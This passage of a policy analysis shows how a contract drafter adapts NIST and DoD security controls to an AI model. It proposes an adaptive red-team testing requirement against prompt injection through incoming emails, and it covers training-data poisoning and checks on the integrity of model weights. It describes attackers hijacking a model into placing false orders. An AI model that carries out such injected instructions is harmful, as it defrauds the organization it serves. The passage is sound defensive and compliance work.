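Official lists are of little help to the drafter. Neither NIST's list of possible controls for predictive AI nor DoD's list for systems in use includes SI-10(6). DoD does assign SI-10(3) to models, which requires a system to behave predictably when it receives invalid inputs. That requirement makes sense for a form, but it is hard to apply to an email because it is hard to define what makes a sentence invalid.

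What the office needs is for hijacks to be rare, and for someone to know how rare. No control states that outcome, so the drafter writes a new component:

> Prevent untrusted data injections. Where a trained model reads text from outside the organization, replace this requirement with the following:
>
> - Have testers try to make the model take an unauthorized action, and let them adapt their attacks after each failure.
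> - Make at least 300 attempts before first use, after each change of model, and every three months.
> - Report how many attempts succeeded and what share of ordinary tasks the system completed.
> - Keep the system out of service if the share of successful attacks exceeds the authorizing official's limit.

This text would not benefit the parts application, because its database does not interpret free text as instructions. The component therefore stays specific to AI.

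The limits on the assistant's account matter because even 300 failed attacks could not rule out a true success rate of about 1%. If an attacker sent 1,000 emails and 1% worked, they would produce ten false orders worth at most $20,000, all delivered to addresses on file. Without the limits, one successful attack could cost much more.

### The outcome

After the drafter splits three of the eight requirements, there are 11 parts:

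| Requirement | Starting control | Same parameter? | Same evidence? | Degree of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login and access: staff | AC-3 | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Login and access: the assistant's account | AC-2(11) | No | Yes | Tailored |
| Patching: ordinary code | SI-2 | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Patching: the model | SI-2 | No | No | Tailored |
| Input checking: the order form | SI-10 | Yes | Yes | Shared |
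| Input checking: documents | None that the model can meet | – | – | AI-specific component |
| Integrity of files | SI-7(1) and SI-7(6) | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Supplier vetting | SR-6 | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Outbound-traffic limits | SC-7(10) | No | Yes | Tailored |
| Two-person approval for copying | AC-3(2) | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Retesting after an update | CM-4(2) | No blank to fill | No | Tailored |

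### If the vendor must also protect the training cluster

Now suppose the contract also covers the vendor's training cluster, the group of machines on which it trains the model, as Section 1513 would allow. The assets now include training data and unfinished versions of the model, and the attacks include poisoning. Several answers change:

| Requirement | Defence network only | With the training cluster | Reason |
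|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of files | Shared | Tailored | Training keeps changing the weights, so there is no approved version to compare them with |
| Supplier vetting | Shared | Shared for companies; AI-specific component for training data | Public web pages have no supplier to vet |
| Outbound-traffic limits | Tailored | Tailored, with a separate route for releases | The finished model has to leave the cluster |
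| Two-person approval | Shared | Shared for copying; tailored for changes to code | Researchers change their code far more often than the parts vendor does |

For integrity, the vendor could fingerprint each version of the model as the training software saves it and check the fingerprint before training resumes. This would reveal tampering between saves, but not poisoned data that the vendor had accepted as genuine.

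For training data, the drafter could start from SR-4, the control on records of origin, and add a duty to trace data into particular models. SR-4 also covers "associated data". A company that sells training examples is a supplier, unlike a web page, so SR-6 applies to it as usual.

The rule on copying needs no change. Training software saves the model automatically and often, but two people can approve that software once instead of approving every save. For development, DoD also lists CM-5(4), which requires two people to approve changes to chosen parts of a system. If the parts vendor releases new code once a month, it can get two approvals for every change. Researchers might change an experiment dozens of times a day, so for them the drafter would limit CM-5(4) to code that can read the weights.

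The vendor may also ask for more than 30 days to patch the cluster, because a training run can last for weeks. NIST allows the period to vary with the mission and the severity of the flaw. But the vendor can usually save the model, install the patch and resume training, so the drafter has little reason to agree to a longer period for serious flaws.

Covering the training cluster but not the parts vendor's development machines would be inconsistent. The vendor builds and signs each release on those machines, and an attacker who controlled them could add malicious code to a release before the vendor signed it. The drafter could extend both contracts, in the same words, to cover "the systems on which the contractor produces a designated asset". Both contracts would then have the same scope, though some requirements within it would still be specific to one system.

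### Where two drafters could disagree

Drafters could reasonably disagree about whether weights are software or information. SI-7(15) requires organizations to authenticate "software or firmware components" before installing them, but doesn't mention information. One drafter might apply it to weights because they determine what the system does, while another might argue that weights are data that a program reads, like a map in a navigation system, and that only SI-7(6) applies. DoD marks SI-7(15) as a priority for models, which suggests that it regards them as software. The safest course is to name weights in the blank in SI-7(15), so that no contractor can skip the signature check by calling them data.

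The classification of prompt injection is also open to dispute. A drafter who puts more weight on the wording would argue that SI-10(6) already states the outcome and the new tests only explain how to check it, so the requirement is tailored rather than new. The department would then have one less AI-specific rule to defend. But the word "prevent" would stay in force for a system that cannot comply, and an assessor might accept a filter as proof. The new component describes more accurately what the contractor can achieve.

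Drafters could also disagree about the phrase "designated asset". A drafter who prioritized Section 1513's call for narrow tailoring would write "model weights", which a small contractor would understand at once. The general phrase also covers the order history, but a contractor has to check a separate list to learn which assets are designated, and someone in the department has to keep that list current.

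Drafters who agree on every word could still report different amounts of sharing. Counting the original eight requirements gives three fully shared, or 38%, while counting the 11 parts gives six, or 55%. A percentage in an official report would mean little unless the department also published the requirements and explained how it had divided them.
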